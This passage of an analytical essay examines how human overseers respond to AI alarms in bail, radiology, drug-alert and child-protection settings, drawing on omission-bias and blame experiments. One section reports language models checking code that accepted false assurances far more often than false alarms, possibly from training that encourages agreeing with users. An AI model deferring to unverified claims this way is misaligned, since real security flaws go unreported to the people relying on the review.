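A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is less favourable to the algorithm. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases. In about half of them, chosen at random, the judge saw a risk tool's recommendation either to impose cash bail or to release the defendant on a signature. Seeing the recommendation did not change the judges' error rate. Following the tool alone would have produced more errors than the judges made, especially needless cash bail. These results are interim.

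The case counts in the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the alarms had some effect on judges, though judges still dismissed almost half of them. When the tool advised cash bail, judges released 57% of defendants without seeing the recommendation and 48% after seeing it.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Angelova and colleagues made the algorithm release as many people as each judge did. In Wisconsin the tool used its own cutoff and recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges working without it imposed cash bail in 25%. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge does and still set the cutoff in the wrong place. The Wisconsin error rate also weights misses and false alarms equally, so someone who thought misses were far worse might still prefer the tool.

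Humans add little to newer AI's accuracy in some tests. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 2026) gave questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception to more than 420 online participants and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The AI was wrong and the humans right on only 8.9% of questions. The AI alone scored 68.9%, and choosing between its answer and the humans' based on each side's confidence raised accuracy to just 69.3%.

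The researchers then showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, mostly because they adopted correct answers rather than caught the AI's errors. But these participants had no special training or private information, so the result is weaker evidence about radiologists or judges.

### False alarms that nobody sues over

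The argument for confirming every alarm depends on counting the harm from false alarms properly. If a false alarm does 1.4 units of harm instead of 1, following one's own reading is again slightly better than confirming every alarm, even when a miss does 30 units of harm. An error of that size would be easy to make, because people harmed by false alarms seldom complain or sue.

In Shavell's model, victims sue only when their harm is greater than the cost of suing. In his example, an accident does 100 units of harm, a precaution costing 1 unit would almost always prevent it, and a lawsuit costs 200. Nobody sues, so nobody takes the precaution, and society loses 100 units. If victims did sue, the expected loss would be about 4 units, including the cost of the rare lawsuit.

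False alarms often do harm that overseers are never blamed for. A patient who loses an afternoon to a needless scan and worries about it will rarely sue, but one whose bleed was missed may well. Someone jailed needlessly may lose much more, but can't easily prove that they would have behaved well if released. An overseer who is blamed for every miss and never for a false alarm has a decision threshold of zero, so they will confirm an alarm however unlikely the threat. Holding overseers responsible for the full harm of a miss therefore gives them the right incentive only if false alarms also have consequences for them.

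### Counting the same caution twice

A designer who knows that misses do serious harm may already have set the AI to flag less suspicious cases. The Wisconsin tool turns risk scores into recommendations using a formula that, according to Ben-Michael and colleagues' preprint, accounts for how much misbehaviour the jurisdiction will tolerate. Angelova and colleagues likewise treat an algorithm's cutoff as reflecting its designer's preferences. An overseer who then confirms doubtful alarms to avoid misses may be applying the same caution a second time.

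Suppose a miss costs 30 and the designer makes the AI in the running example much more sensitive. It now flags 25% of harmless cases and, if its scores follow bell curves, about 97% of threats. Only 7.3% of its 2,644 alarms are real, and a flagged case that looks clear to the overseer has a 1.9% chance of being a threat. This is below the 3.2% threshold, so the overseer should go back to dismissing such cases. Following their own reading costs about 1,655 units, compared with 2,450 for confirming every alarm.

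The overseer is still right to use a low threshold, since a miss is as harmful as before. But it is a mistake to treat the alarm as equally strong evidence after the designer has made it easier to trigger. An overseer who still believes that 15.5% of alarms are real will estimate a 4.4% chance that a clear-looking case is real, and will confirm the alarm. To avoid this error, overseers need to know how often the current alarms are correct.

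### A review that cannot change the outcome

If confirming every alarm is the best policy, the time overseers spend reading flagged cases is wasted. The organisation could act on the alarms automatically and give the overseers other work. It should not present the review as a safeguard. A defendant who hears that a judge reviews every recommendation will reasonably assume that a good argument could persuade the judge to reject one.

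One reason to keep people reading the cases is that the AI may get worse. If a software update doubled the number of false alarms to 1,960, a flagged case that looked clear would have only a 2.2% chance of being a threat, and the overseer should start dismissing such alarms even with a miss cost of 30. But overseers may not notice the change unaided. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that bad AI predictions tend to make human experts perform worse. An organisation that relies on its overseers to detect a failing AI would need to record their readings before they confirm an alarm, then compare those readings with the actual outcomes.

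## The case that overseers resist alarms, and the evidence on omission bias

Bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues rejected 54% of the algorithm's recommendations to detain. One explanation for this kind of resistance is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. A judge who jails a harmless defendant has done the harm personally, but can blame the defendant for any harm that follows a release. Another explanation is that overseers stop paying attention to a system that has raised many false alarms. If either effect is strong enough, overseers will keep dismissing alarms even when a miss would bring them heavy blame.

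### Experiments on omission bias

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10. Baron and Ritov (1994) recount in *Reference points and omission bias* that most people answered well below 9, and that the reluctant ones accepted about 5 on average. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

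The reluctance was much weaker when the experimenters said the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. Omission bias also seems to matter outside the laboratory. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (1994), Asch, Baron and colleagues surveyed subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Mothers who showed the bias were more resistant to the real vaccine.

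Vaccination is complicated and many people already have strong views on it, so Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) used simpler stories in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*. In one, a tennis player, John, knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's house dressing. John either recommends the dressing or says nothing while his opponent orders it. In both versions, he wants his opponent to fall ill, and the opponent does. Of 57 participants, 37 rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one rated it as worse. In another story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or keeps quiet, and an innocent driver gets the fine. For this story, 39 participants rated silence as less bad and nobody rated it as worse.

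Participants also imagined serving on a jury in a lawsuit against John. Thirty-four would have made him pay more for recommending the dressing than for keeping quiet, 14 would have made him pay the same for both, and none would have made him pay more for keeping quiet. Most of those who judged keeping quiet less harshly said John had played a smaller part in causing the illness when he did so.

Another of their experiments comes closer to an overseer's position. A patient has an infection with a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage, and a procedure would remove that risk but has a 15% chance of causing the same damage. Other versions swapped the two risks. Participants rated each option from −100 to 100, and across all versions they rated treatment 16 points lower than doing nothing. One participant who preferred the riskier option of doing nothing explained that with treatment "the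 blame would be yours if brain damage occurred".

But when treatment was the safer option, participants preferred doing nothing in only 13% of comparisons. Those who imagined being the doctor rated treatment 53 on average and doing nothing −38. Most people judged a harmful act more harshly than a harmful omission but still recommended acting when it was clearly safer.

These early studies showed participants the act and the omission side by side, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore repeated the tennis and witness experiment with 313 Americans, each of whom saw only one ending of each story. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. Participants again rated the acts as more immoral, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, and would award more compensation for them, by 0.40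 to 0.53. With a gap of 0.45, a randomly chosen reader of the harmful act would give a harsher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the omission about 62% of the time.

Unlike overseers, both characters in the stories want to cause harm. Participants in the replication saw the acts as more intentional than the omissions, which may explain some of the difference in blame. People are unlikely to suspect a radiologist of wanting to harm the patient, whichever way the radiologist decides.

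*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 21 samples from 13 articles and found an average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The bias was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. There were some signs that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect survived most corrections for this. There was also some evidence that a person's responsibilities matter, though this is uncertain because there were so few studies. It would make sense, since people blame a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown far more than a passer-by who does the same, and an overseer's job, like a lifeguard's, is to respond.

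### How much blame the bias can offset

The vaccination study gives a rough idea of how strong omission bias would have to be to protect an overseer from pressure to defer. A parent who accepts a vaccine risk of at most 5 to avoid a flu risk of 10 treats a death from the vaccine as twice as bad as a death from the flu. Suppose the overseer in the running example has the same bias, and confirming an alarm feels like acting while dismissing it feels like doing nothing. Acting on a false alarm then feels like 2 units of harm instead of 1, which raises the decision threshold from 10% to 2 ÷ 11, or about 18%.

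With no extra penalty for misses, the overseer's decisions stay the same, because 18% still lies between the 4.4% chance of a threat after a clear reading and the 42% chance after a reading of "threat". The bias makes a difference once blame enters. The overseer now confirms every alarm only if

36 × (9 + Δ) = 784 × 2

or beyond, which means a penalty of at least 34.6 units. Without the bias, 12.8 was enough. An overseer with this bias could therefore face a penalty of 18 for each miss, which made the unbiased overseer defer completely, and go on dismissing alarms that look false.

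A much stronger bias would make the overseer ignore alarms even when the case looks like a threat. In the running example, harm from acting would have to feel at least 6.6 times as bad as harm from not acting. Some people may have a bias that strong. When Baron and Ritov repeated the vaccination experiment in 1994 with 41 people, about 20% said they would probably refuse a vaccine that killed 1 child in 10,000 to prevent a flu that killed 10, which implies they gave a vaccine death more than ten times the weight of a flu death. About 34% would probably refuse when the vaccine killed 5, which implies a weight of more than two. So between a fifth and a third of this small group had a bias strong enough to make the overseer in the example ignore a probable threat.

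Omission bias may itself be a response to blame, although these calculations treat the two as separate. People judge someone who poisons a victim more harshly than someone who withholds the antidote. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission strategy*, argue that this pattern can explain why people choose omissions, because they expect less condemnation for them. In line with this, *When taking action means accepting responsibility* links omission bias among parents to a stronger expectation of being morally at fault if a vaccine has side effects. If overseers prefer omissions because omissions usually attract less blame, the preference should disappear in any job where people blame them more for ignoring an alarm than for acting on it.

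### Whether the vaccination studies show a bias

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, argue that the vaccination research had not shown that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate, or that such reluctance would be a mistake. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate if the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced. Someone with omission bias would be expected to refuse, since the vaccine offers no benefit to offset the discomfort of acting. A clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate.

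Two further experiments traced part of the earlier result to how researchers had asked the question. Naming the highest acceptable death rate is unusual and difficult, and critics of the method think a plain choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating better shows what people want. Participants' choices depended mainly on how much they expected to regret each possible bad outcome. Some chose to vaccinate and others refused, both to avoid regret, and few mentioned action or inaction when explaining their choice.

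Unlike omission bias, this account predicts that regret could push overseers either to confirm an alarm or to dismiss it, depending on which error they find easier to imagine. An overseer who imagines learning that a patient died after a dismissed alarm may confirm the alarm to avoid feeling terrible. Another might dismiss it for fear of putting a patient through a pointless operation.

Baron and Ritov (2004) replied in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* with new experiments that again found the bias, using methods meant to avoid the earlier problems. They conceded that people differ a great deal and that some have the opposite bias, towards action. They also concluded that people care more about whether harm is caused directly or indirectly than about action versus inaction as such. In their view, the bias is worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority have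 it.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. In Baron and Ritov's own 1994 experiment, about two-thirds of participants would probably have accepted a vaccine half as deadly as the flu. It is well established that omission bias affects how people judge others, but much less so that it determines what most people choose. An organisation could expect it to affect some of its overseers, but should not count on it to counteract the effect of blame on the rest.

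If Baron and Ritov are right to emphasize direct causation, resistance to alarms should also vary between jobs. A judge who orders detention directly takes away someone's liberty. A radiologist who confirms a bleed alarm usually prompts a second look at the scan, and any harm comes later, through other people's decisions. Judges should therefore be more reluctant than radiologists to act on a doubtful alarm, even if the expected harm is the same.

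### When dismissing an alarm is the act

In many systems, dismissing an alarm requires action, though the discussion so far has counted ignoring one as doing nothing. The overseer may have to click a button, select a reason and sign the decision. Otherwise, the case may go ahead to treatment or investigation. Omission bias should then make the overseer *more* likely to let the alarm stand.

A 1994 study by Baron and Ritov supports this reasoning. It asked 89 people about medication for high cholesterol. In one version, participants had to choose between staying on their current drug and switching to a new one, and they showed no clear preference. When both options led to the same cholesterol level, 30% tended to rate staying more highly and 25% tended to rate switching more highly. In the other version, the pharmacy would keep supplying the current drug unless the patient asked the doctor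 to change the prescription. In that version, 44% favoured doing nothing and 22% favoured switching. Participants gave similar answers when they imagined being the doctor instead of the patient.

The current drug was the same in both versions, so participants were not simply attached to it. They preferred it when keeping it required no action. Ritov and Baron had found something even more striking in 1992, when they told people that keeping things as they were required action and that doing nothing would bring about the change. People then favoured the change. (The psychologist Maurice Schweitzer did find some attachment to the current state of affairs when both options required action, so doing nothing may not be the whole explanation.)

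The usual explanation is that people compare an outcome with what would have happened if the person had done nothing. In another of the 1994 experiments, two investors ended the year with the same profit, and both would have earned more if they had chosen differently. One had switched shares and the other had kept the old ones. About two-thirds of the 62 participants thought the investor who had kept the old shares would feel better. When both investors had made the better choice, the difference disappeared and perhaps reversed. Acting seems to increase the blame for a bad choice much more than the credit for a good one.

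McLaughlin and Spiess's model instead uses the AI's recommended action as the reference point. When nothing happens until the overseer confirms the alarm, the two reference points favor different choices, because a miss looks bad compared with following the AI's advice and a false alarm looks bad compared with doing nothing. When the alarm takes effect automatically, following the AI and doing nothing are the same, so both reference points make the alarm harder to dismiss.

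The size of the difference could be large. Suppose again that people feel harm from acting as twice as bad as harm from not acting, and that the bias applies only to the harm itself and not to the penalty. In the running example, the overseer's switching point depends on the design of the system:

| What happens after an alarm | What counts as acting | Penalty above which the overseer confirms every alarm |
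| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, unless the overseer confirms it | Confirming | 34.6 |
| The overseer must record one decision or the other | Both | 25.6 |
| It takes effect, unless the overseer stops it | Dismissing | 3.8 |

The AI, the overseer's skill and the real costs are the same in every row. In the middle design both errors feel twice as bad, so the switching point is double the unbiased overseer's 12.8 units. If omission bias affects responses to alarms as it affects decisions about cholesterol drugs, a hospital could turn a resistant overseer into a deferential one by changing what the software does when nobody responds.

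None of these experiments used alarms, so the table shows a prediction. To test it, researchers could randomly assign overseers to the three designs, with the same AI and the same flagged cases in each. They would also need to ask each overseer, before the decision, how likely the alarm is to be correct, because people may take an automatic alarm as a sign that its designers trust it. They would then confirm more often because they thought the alarm more likely to be correct, not because dismissing it felt like an act. Randomly assigning heavier or lighter penalties for misses as well would show whether the design changes how much pressure from blame overseers can resist.

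*The making of Homo Honoratus* (2024) reports a field experiment on debt collection which suggests that wording alone can change whether people see inaction as a choice. Some debtors received a message that treated failure to respond as an oversight, and others received one that treated it as a deliberate decision. In an analysis of nearly 40,000 responses, 12% of the first group repaid, compared with 23.2% of the second. A hospital record that reads "alarm dismissed by Dr Smith" similarly presents inaction as a decision, even if the doctor merely let the warning disappear from the screen. However, the result may not apply to overseers, and the second message may have worked simply because it sounded more threatening.

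### Repeated false alarms

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond less to an alarm that has often been false. Researchers who study how people use machines call the result disuse, which means neglecting a tool that could help. It affects experts as well as novices. According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), false alarms are a main reason programmers ignore or abandon software that scans code for errors.

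In the running example, 84.5% of alarms are false, so an overseer has a 19% chance of seeing ten false alarms in a row and could mistakenly conclude that the system is useless. But responding less to a system with many false alarms can also be correct. Suppose the AI gets worse until only 2% of its alarms are real, and the overseer judges cases correctly 80% of the time. Even a flagged case that looks like a threat to the overseer then has only a 7.5% chance of being one, which is below the 10% threshold, so the overseer should dismiss every alarm without reading the cases. For this overseer, the same is true whenever fewer than 2.7% of alarms are real.

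An overseer who faces no extra penalty starts dismissing alarms unread sooner if reading them takes effort. If reading a case takes 0.2 units of effort, as in the earlier example, it is worthwhile only when more than 5.4% of alarms are real.

With a penalty of 18 for each miss, the overseer reads alarms as long as at least about 1.8% of them are real. If 3% are real, blame therefore makes the overseer read cases they would otherwise have dismissed unread. They don't defer to the alarm after a reading that finds no threat, because that reading lowers the chance of a threat to 0.8%, far below the 3.6% at which they would confirm it. When so few alarms are real, unequal blame leads to too much checking rather than too much confirming, because the extra checks take more effort than the harm they prevent justifies.

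Drug warnings are the standard example of alarm fatigue, which is the same effect in people who face a constant stream of alerts. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the ordering software may warn about an allergy, a wrong dose or a dangerous combination. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed the research and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that doctors overrode 53% of 157,483 alerts. Both studies are old, and the software applied fixed rules instead of a trained model, but they show that doctors who could face a malpractice suit still dismiss very large numbers of warnings.

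Nanji and colleagues also had a sample of the overrides reviewed, and about half were appropriate. The share was 92% for allergy warnings but only 12% for warnings about patients with weak kidneys. Doctors mostly used their own knowledge well when they overrode allergy warnings, but they may have wrongly overridden so many kidney warnings because they had stopped reading them.

A high override rate is therefore poor evidence of independence. An overseer who dismisses every alarm unread is no more independent than one who confirms every alarm unread, because in both cases the overseer's own evidence has no effect on the decision.

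### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

To find out whether overseers resist the right alarms, researchers need cases in which they know the machine was wrong. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score, which an algorithm calculates from government records, to help decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse and neglect. For a time, a software fault gave some families the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

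Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to go against it. Child protection is a hard test for the idea that people resist alarms, because a worker who turns away a call about a child who later dies can expect severe public criticism. But the workers had good evidence of their own, because they had spoken to the caller about the latest allegation, while the algorithm relied on past records.

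The study doesn't measure blame, so it can't show how much more often the workers would have corrected the tool if they had feared misses less. It also covers only one county and an early version of one tool. Later work on the same hotline supports the view that workers use their own judgement. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) analysed four years of decisions. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points with the workers' decisions, and would have been 20 if the county had followed the algorithm alone. The workers therefore changed the outcome, although a smaller gap doesn't by itself mean that decisions were more accurate.

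### Language models as overseers

Resistance to false alarms can also appear without any fear of a lawsuit. In October 2026, Liu and Gao tested language models that check computer code for security flaws, and gave them notes that supposedly came from an analysis tool. Some notes were false alarms, claiming that a safety check was missing when it was there, and others were false assurances, claiming that a missing check was present. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. The assurances reduced the share of real flaws it found from 75% to 64%, whereas false alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. The pattern was common, but one model disputed assurances more often than alarms. When the researchers asked deepseek-chat to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false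 assurances, so the gap came mainly from whether it checked. Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm prompts a model to look for the missing check while an assurance gives it a reason to stop looking. Their experiments do not establish this, and they mention other possible causes, such as training that encourages models to agree with users.

### Frequent alarms and rare ones

An alarm about a check in a specific line of code is easy to refute, because anyone can look at the line and see whether the check is there. Ease of refutation also matters a great deal in the model of blame. An overseer whose readings were right 95% of the time kept using their own judgement until the penalty for a miss reached 94 units, while one who was right 70% of the time started deferring to the alarm at 3.7 units.

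If acting on a false alarm means an hour of phone calls, the overseer also has a personal reason to avoid it, which offsets some of the blame for misses. Suppose this trouble counts as 1 unit, the same as the harm the false alarm does to everyone else. The 95% overseer then keeps dismissing alarms that look false until the penalty reaches about 198 units. The 70% overseer sends cases to another department and has no such trouble, so their threshold is still 3.7 units.

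Overseers are therefore most likely to resist alarms that are frequent, minor and quick to refute. A pharmacist who sees dozens of dosage warnings a day can check most of them against the patient's chart in seconds, and would get little else done if they acted on every one. They also see enough warnings to learn which kinds are usually false. The main danger is that they will dismiss a correct warning without reading it.

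Alarms about rare, grave threats are different in almost every respect. Suppose a system flags users who may be planning violence, one alarm in 500 is real, and an overseer reviews 100 a year. The overseer has an 82% chance of going a year without seeing a real threat, and a 37% chance of going five years. Experience alone might teach them to ignore the system. But they usually can't refute an alarm by reading a conversation, they may pass the case to the police with little consequence for themselves, and people will remember a dismissed alarm that came before a killing. Under these conditions, a slight omission bias or a long run of false alarms is unlikely to outweigh the fear of blame for a miss.

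## Whom people blame when an overseer and an alarm disagree

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, an overseer who dismisses an alarm and is wrong faces an extra penalty. Whether real overseers face one depends on the jurors, managers and members of the public who judge them. In most experiments, these groups put some extra blame on people who went against an AI and were wrong, but the amount varied widely, and one pair of studies found none.

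### Bleeds that the AI had flagged

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in two invented malpractice suits, and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who was treated late and died. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, participants read one of five versions, chosen at random. One version didn't mention AI. In the others, an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate.

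In the brain-bleed case, the share of jurors who sided with the patient was:

| What jurors read | Sided with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 56.3% |
| AI also missed the bleed | about 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and its error rate was known | about 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

Compared with the version without AI, about 17 fewer jurors in every 100 sided with the radiologist when the AI correctly flagged the bleed, and only about six more did when the AI missed it.

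The result fits McLaughlin and Spiess's assumption, but the extra penalty it implies is small. Suppose a radiologist's expected loss from a miss is proportional to the chance of losing in court, and that without AI this loss equals the real harm, which is 9 units in the running example. The flag multiplies the chance of losing by 72.9 ÷ 56.3, or about 1.3, so the expected loss rises to about 11.7 units, an extra penalty of 2.7. An overseer who is right 80% of the time confirms every alarm only if the penalty reaches 12.8 units, and one who is right 70% of the time only if it reaches 3.7. If fear of juries makes radiologists defer completely, most of the pressure must come from blame that was already unequal before the AI was introduced.

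Some of the extra blame may also be fair. Under a negligence rule, jurors have to decide whether a careful radiologist would have seen the bleed. A bleed that the software found was probably easier to see than one it missed, so a sensible juror should be harsher on a radiologist who missed it, even without any special respect for AI. However, this reasoning covers only how well the radiologist read the scan. Whether it was reasonable to dismiss the alarm also depends on how many such alarms are false, and jurors who know that this one was true may not think to ask about the others.

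The error rate in the table is the false omission rate, the share of scans the AI labels clear that contain a bleed. In the running example it is 20 in 8,840, or 0.2%. Bernstein explains the effect of disclosure by saying that "people often fall into a trap of thinking that AI is magic" and sympathise more with radiologists who contradict an AI once they know it makes mistakes.

This explanation fits the radiologist who dismissed a flag better than it fits the fall from 50% to 33%, where the radiologist and the AI agreed. Jurors who believed the AI was nearly perfect should already have counted it in the radiologist's favour that the AI found nothing either. Perhaps a low error rate persuaded them that this bleed was unusually hard to see. If so, disclosing the false omission rate would help the defence most when it is low, and a high rate might not help the radiologist at all.

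### A judge who released a drunk driver

The legal scholar Harry Surden predicted that judges would face the same pressure. If a judge released a defendant with a high risk score who then committed a crime, critics could point to the score. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested a scenario very close to Surden's in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. A judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian in another drunken accident. In some versions an algorithm had recommended prison and the judge overrode it, while in others it had recommended probation and the judge agreed. In further versions the advice came from an experienced probation officer, or from both the officer and the algorithm. A control group read about a judge who received no advice.

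About 2,800 Americans in two samples rated how much they blamed the judge. Compared with a judge who had no advice, blame was higher by about 6% of the scale's length for a judge who overrode the algorithm and by about 9% for one who followed it. These two increases did not differ significantly, and advice from the probation officer had much the same effect. None of the advice changed how likely people were to vote for the judge. In a further sample of 1,423 people, the increases were smaller and no longer statistically significant, and overriding the algorithm again drew no more blame than following it.

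The averages conceal a disagreement among participants. When the judge had overridden the algorithm, people with the most trust in experts assigned about 33% more blame than people with the least trust. Those with little trust in experts seem to have thought it reasonable to ignore the advice. Many participants also thought the judge who agreed with the algorithm should have relied more on personal judgement, and they blamed the judge more for it. One wrote of judges that "they hold the office". (This last explanation is tentative, since Ozer and colleagues warn that their analysis of it was not very robust.)

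Bernstein's experiment and the one by Ozer and colleagues both compared misses that the AI had warned about with misses that the AI had also made. The warning raised the share of jurors who sided with the patient against the radiologist by about 23 percentage points, but it didn't increase blame of the judge. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Bernstein asked about legal liability, while Ozer and colleagues asked about blame, and people may expect judges to decide alone more than they expect radiologists to.

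Another possible reason is that the bleed was already visible on the scan, whereas nobody could have known in advance that the driver would drink again. The AI's correct flag shows that the radiologist could have found the bleed, but a correct prediction about the driver is much weaker evidence that the judge overlooked something, since a high-risk defendant who reoffends might easily not have done so. If this is right, overseers who look for something already present, such as a tumour or a weapon in a bag, should face a larger penalty for dismissing alarms than overseers who forecast behaviour. Nobody has tested this directly, but an experimenter could keep the profession the same and change only whether the AI detects or predicts.

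### When following the advice causes the harm

Every participant in these two experiments judged a miss. The argument that blame pushes overseers to defer also requires people to judge an overseer less harshly for acting on an AI's false alarm. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) comes closer to testing this, though its AI recommends a drug dose and doesn't raise an alarm.

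In the story, a doctor is treating a woman with ovarian cancer, and the hospital's AI recommends either the standard chemotherapy dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepts the recommendation or rejects it and gives the other dose. Each participant read one of the four resulting versions. The treatment harms the patient in every version, so the AI is wrong when the doctor accepts its advice and right when the doctor rejects it.

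Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. This question corresponds to the legal standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonably careful professional, so a higher rating means less risk of liability. The survey took place in March 2020, and the results cover 1,356 US adults who passed the comprehension checks.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German adults, and reported the results in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They also recruited 248 doctors from four German university hospitals, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the judge appoints. The average ratings are easiest to compare if one groups them by the dose the patient received:

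| Who rated the doctor | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | Non-standard dose, as AI advised | Non-standard dose, against AI advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The replication prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. The differences between groups that it reports confirm that 6.07 is correct.)

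In the 2020 survey, going against the AI's advice lowered the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the patient got. Giving the non-standard dose lowered it by 0.68 points, whatever the AI had advised. The two effects add up, so a doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose is rated 1.90 points lower than one who follows it. For a doctor who rejects advice to give the non-standard dose, the loss is only 0.54 points, because returning to standard care offsets 0.68 of the 1.22 points lost for ignoring the AI.

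The American replication found the same pattern with smaller effects. Going against the AI lowered the rating by 0.42 points for either dose, and departing from standard care lowered it by 0.29. Rejecting standard advice therefore lowered the rating from 5.45 to 4.74, while rejecting non-standard advice lowered it from 5.16 to 5.03, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that doctors have a strong incentive to follow AI advice that agrees with standard care and are freer to choose when it does not.

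How much blame an overseer risks by dismissing an alarm depends largely on whether the AI's recommendation matches standard care. If a hospital's protocol sends every flagged scan to a second reader, a radiologist who dismisses a flag departs from both standard care and the AI's recommendation. If an AI recommends an operation that most surgeons would not perform, a surgeon who refuses has standard care as a defence. A hospital can therefore make dismissing alarms riskier for its staff just by writing the AI into its protocol.

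Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication, and the four stories rank in the same order as before. But the effect of going against the AI is about a third of its earlier size. Suppose we pick one reader at random from those who saw the doctor accept standard advice and another from those who saw the doctor reject it. In 2020, the first reader would give the higher rating about 79% of the time, compared with about 62% in 2023. These results don't support Tobia and colleagues' prediction that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. However, two surveys can't establish a trend, particularly as the second excluded a larger share of its participants.

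The German results are less consistent. Doctors were more lenient overall and seemed to care less about standard care than about the AI's advice. They clearly penalised going against the AI only when the patient received the non-standard dose, where the difference was 0.76 points, while German adults clearly did so only when the patient received the standard dose. With 248 doctors divided among four stories, some of this inconsistency is probably due to chance. The doctors may also have had less court experience than the experts judges appoint.

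The harm to the patient was the same in all the stories, so if blame depended only on harm, participants would have judged wrongly accepting the AI's advice and wrongly rejecting it equally harshly. In both surveys, the American participants judged wrong rejection more harshly. This is close to a direct observation of the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. It doesn't prove bias, because a dose that an approved medical AI recommends is more likely to be correct than one it advises against. Giving the recommended dose was therefore arguably more reasonable, even though it turned out badly.

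### Responsibility in teams of humans and AI

An overseer who expects the AI to take the blame for a false alarm has another reason to confirm it. But Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people are reluctant to blame the AI. They ran four experiments with about 1,800 participants. In each, a team of two at a bank processes loan applications and makes a mistake, such as lending people more than they can repay or discriminating against some of them. The first member is always human, and the second is either a human colleague or an AI system. An internal investigation blames the team but doesn't identify which member caused the error. Participants rated the first member's share of the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100.

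Participants gave the human between 7 and 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI than when the partner was another human. In the experiment where they judged someone else, they gave that person about 65% of the responsibility with an AI partner and slightly more than half with a human one. The severity of the mistake made no clear difference. The shift was almost as large for a filing error that made another team work some overtime as for falsified financial information.

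The shift also appeared when participants imagined being the employee, even though people usually prefer to blame others. In the first experiment, they took 48% of the responsibility when they worked with an AI and 41% when they worked with a colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect mostly to autonomy, since participants thought the AI had less freedom to choose its actions. Only one experiment measured perceived autonomy, and differences in it statistically accounted for a little under half of the shift. The effect appeared in all four experiments, though none was preregistered.

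Giving the human more responsibility doesn't by itself cause deference. Suppose that working with an AI increases an overseer's blame for every error by 30%, for misses and false alarms alike. In the running example, the overseer's penalty rises to 1.3 units for a false alarm and 11.7 for a miss. The decision threshold stays at 10% (1.3 ÷ 13). The overseer has more to lose from both errors, so has more reason to read each case carefully. Nyilasy and colleagues did not ask whether the employee had accepted or overruled the AI, so their results can't show whether the extra responsibility falls equally on both errors.

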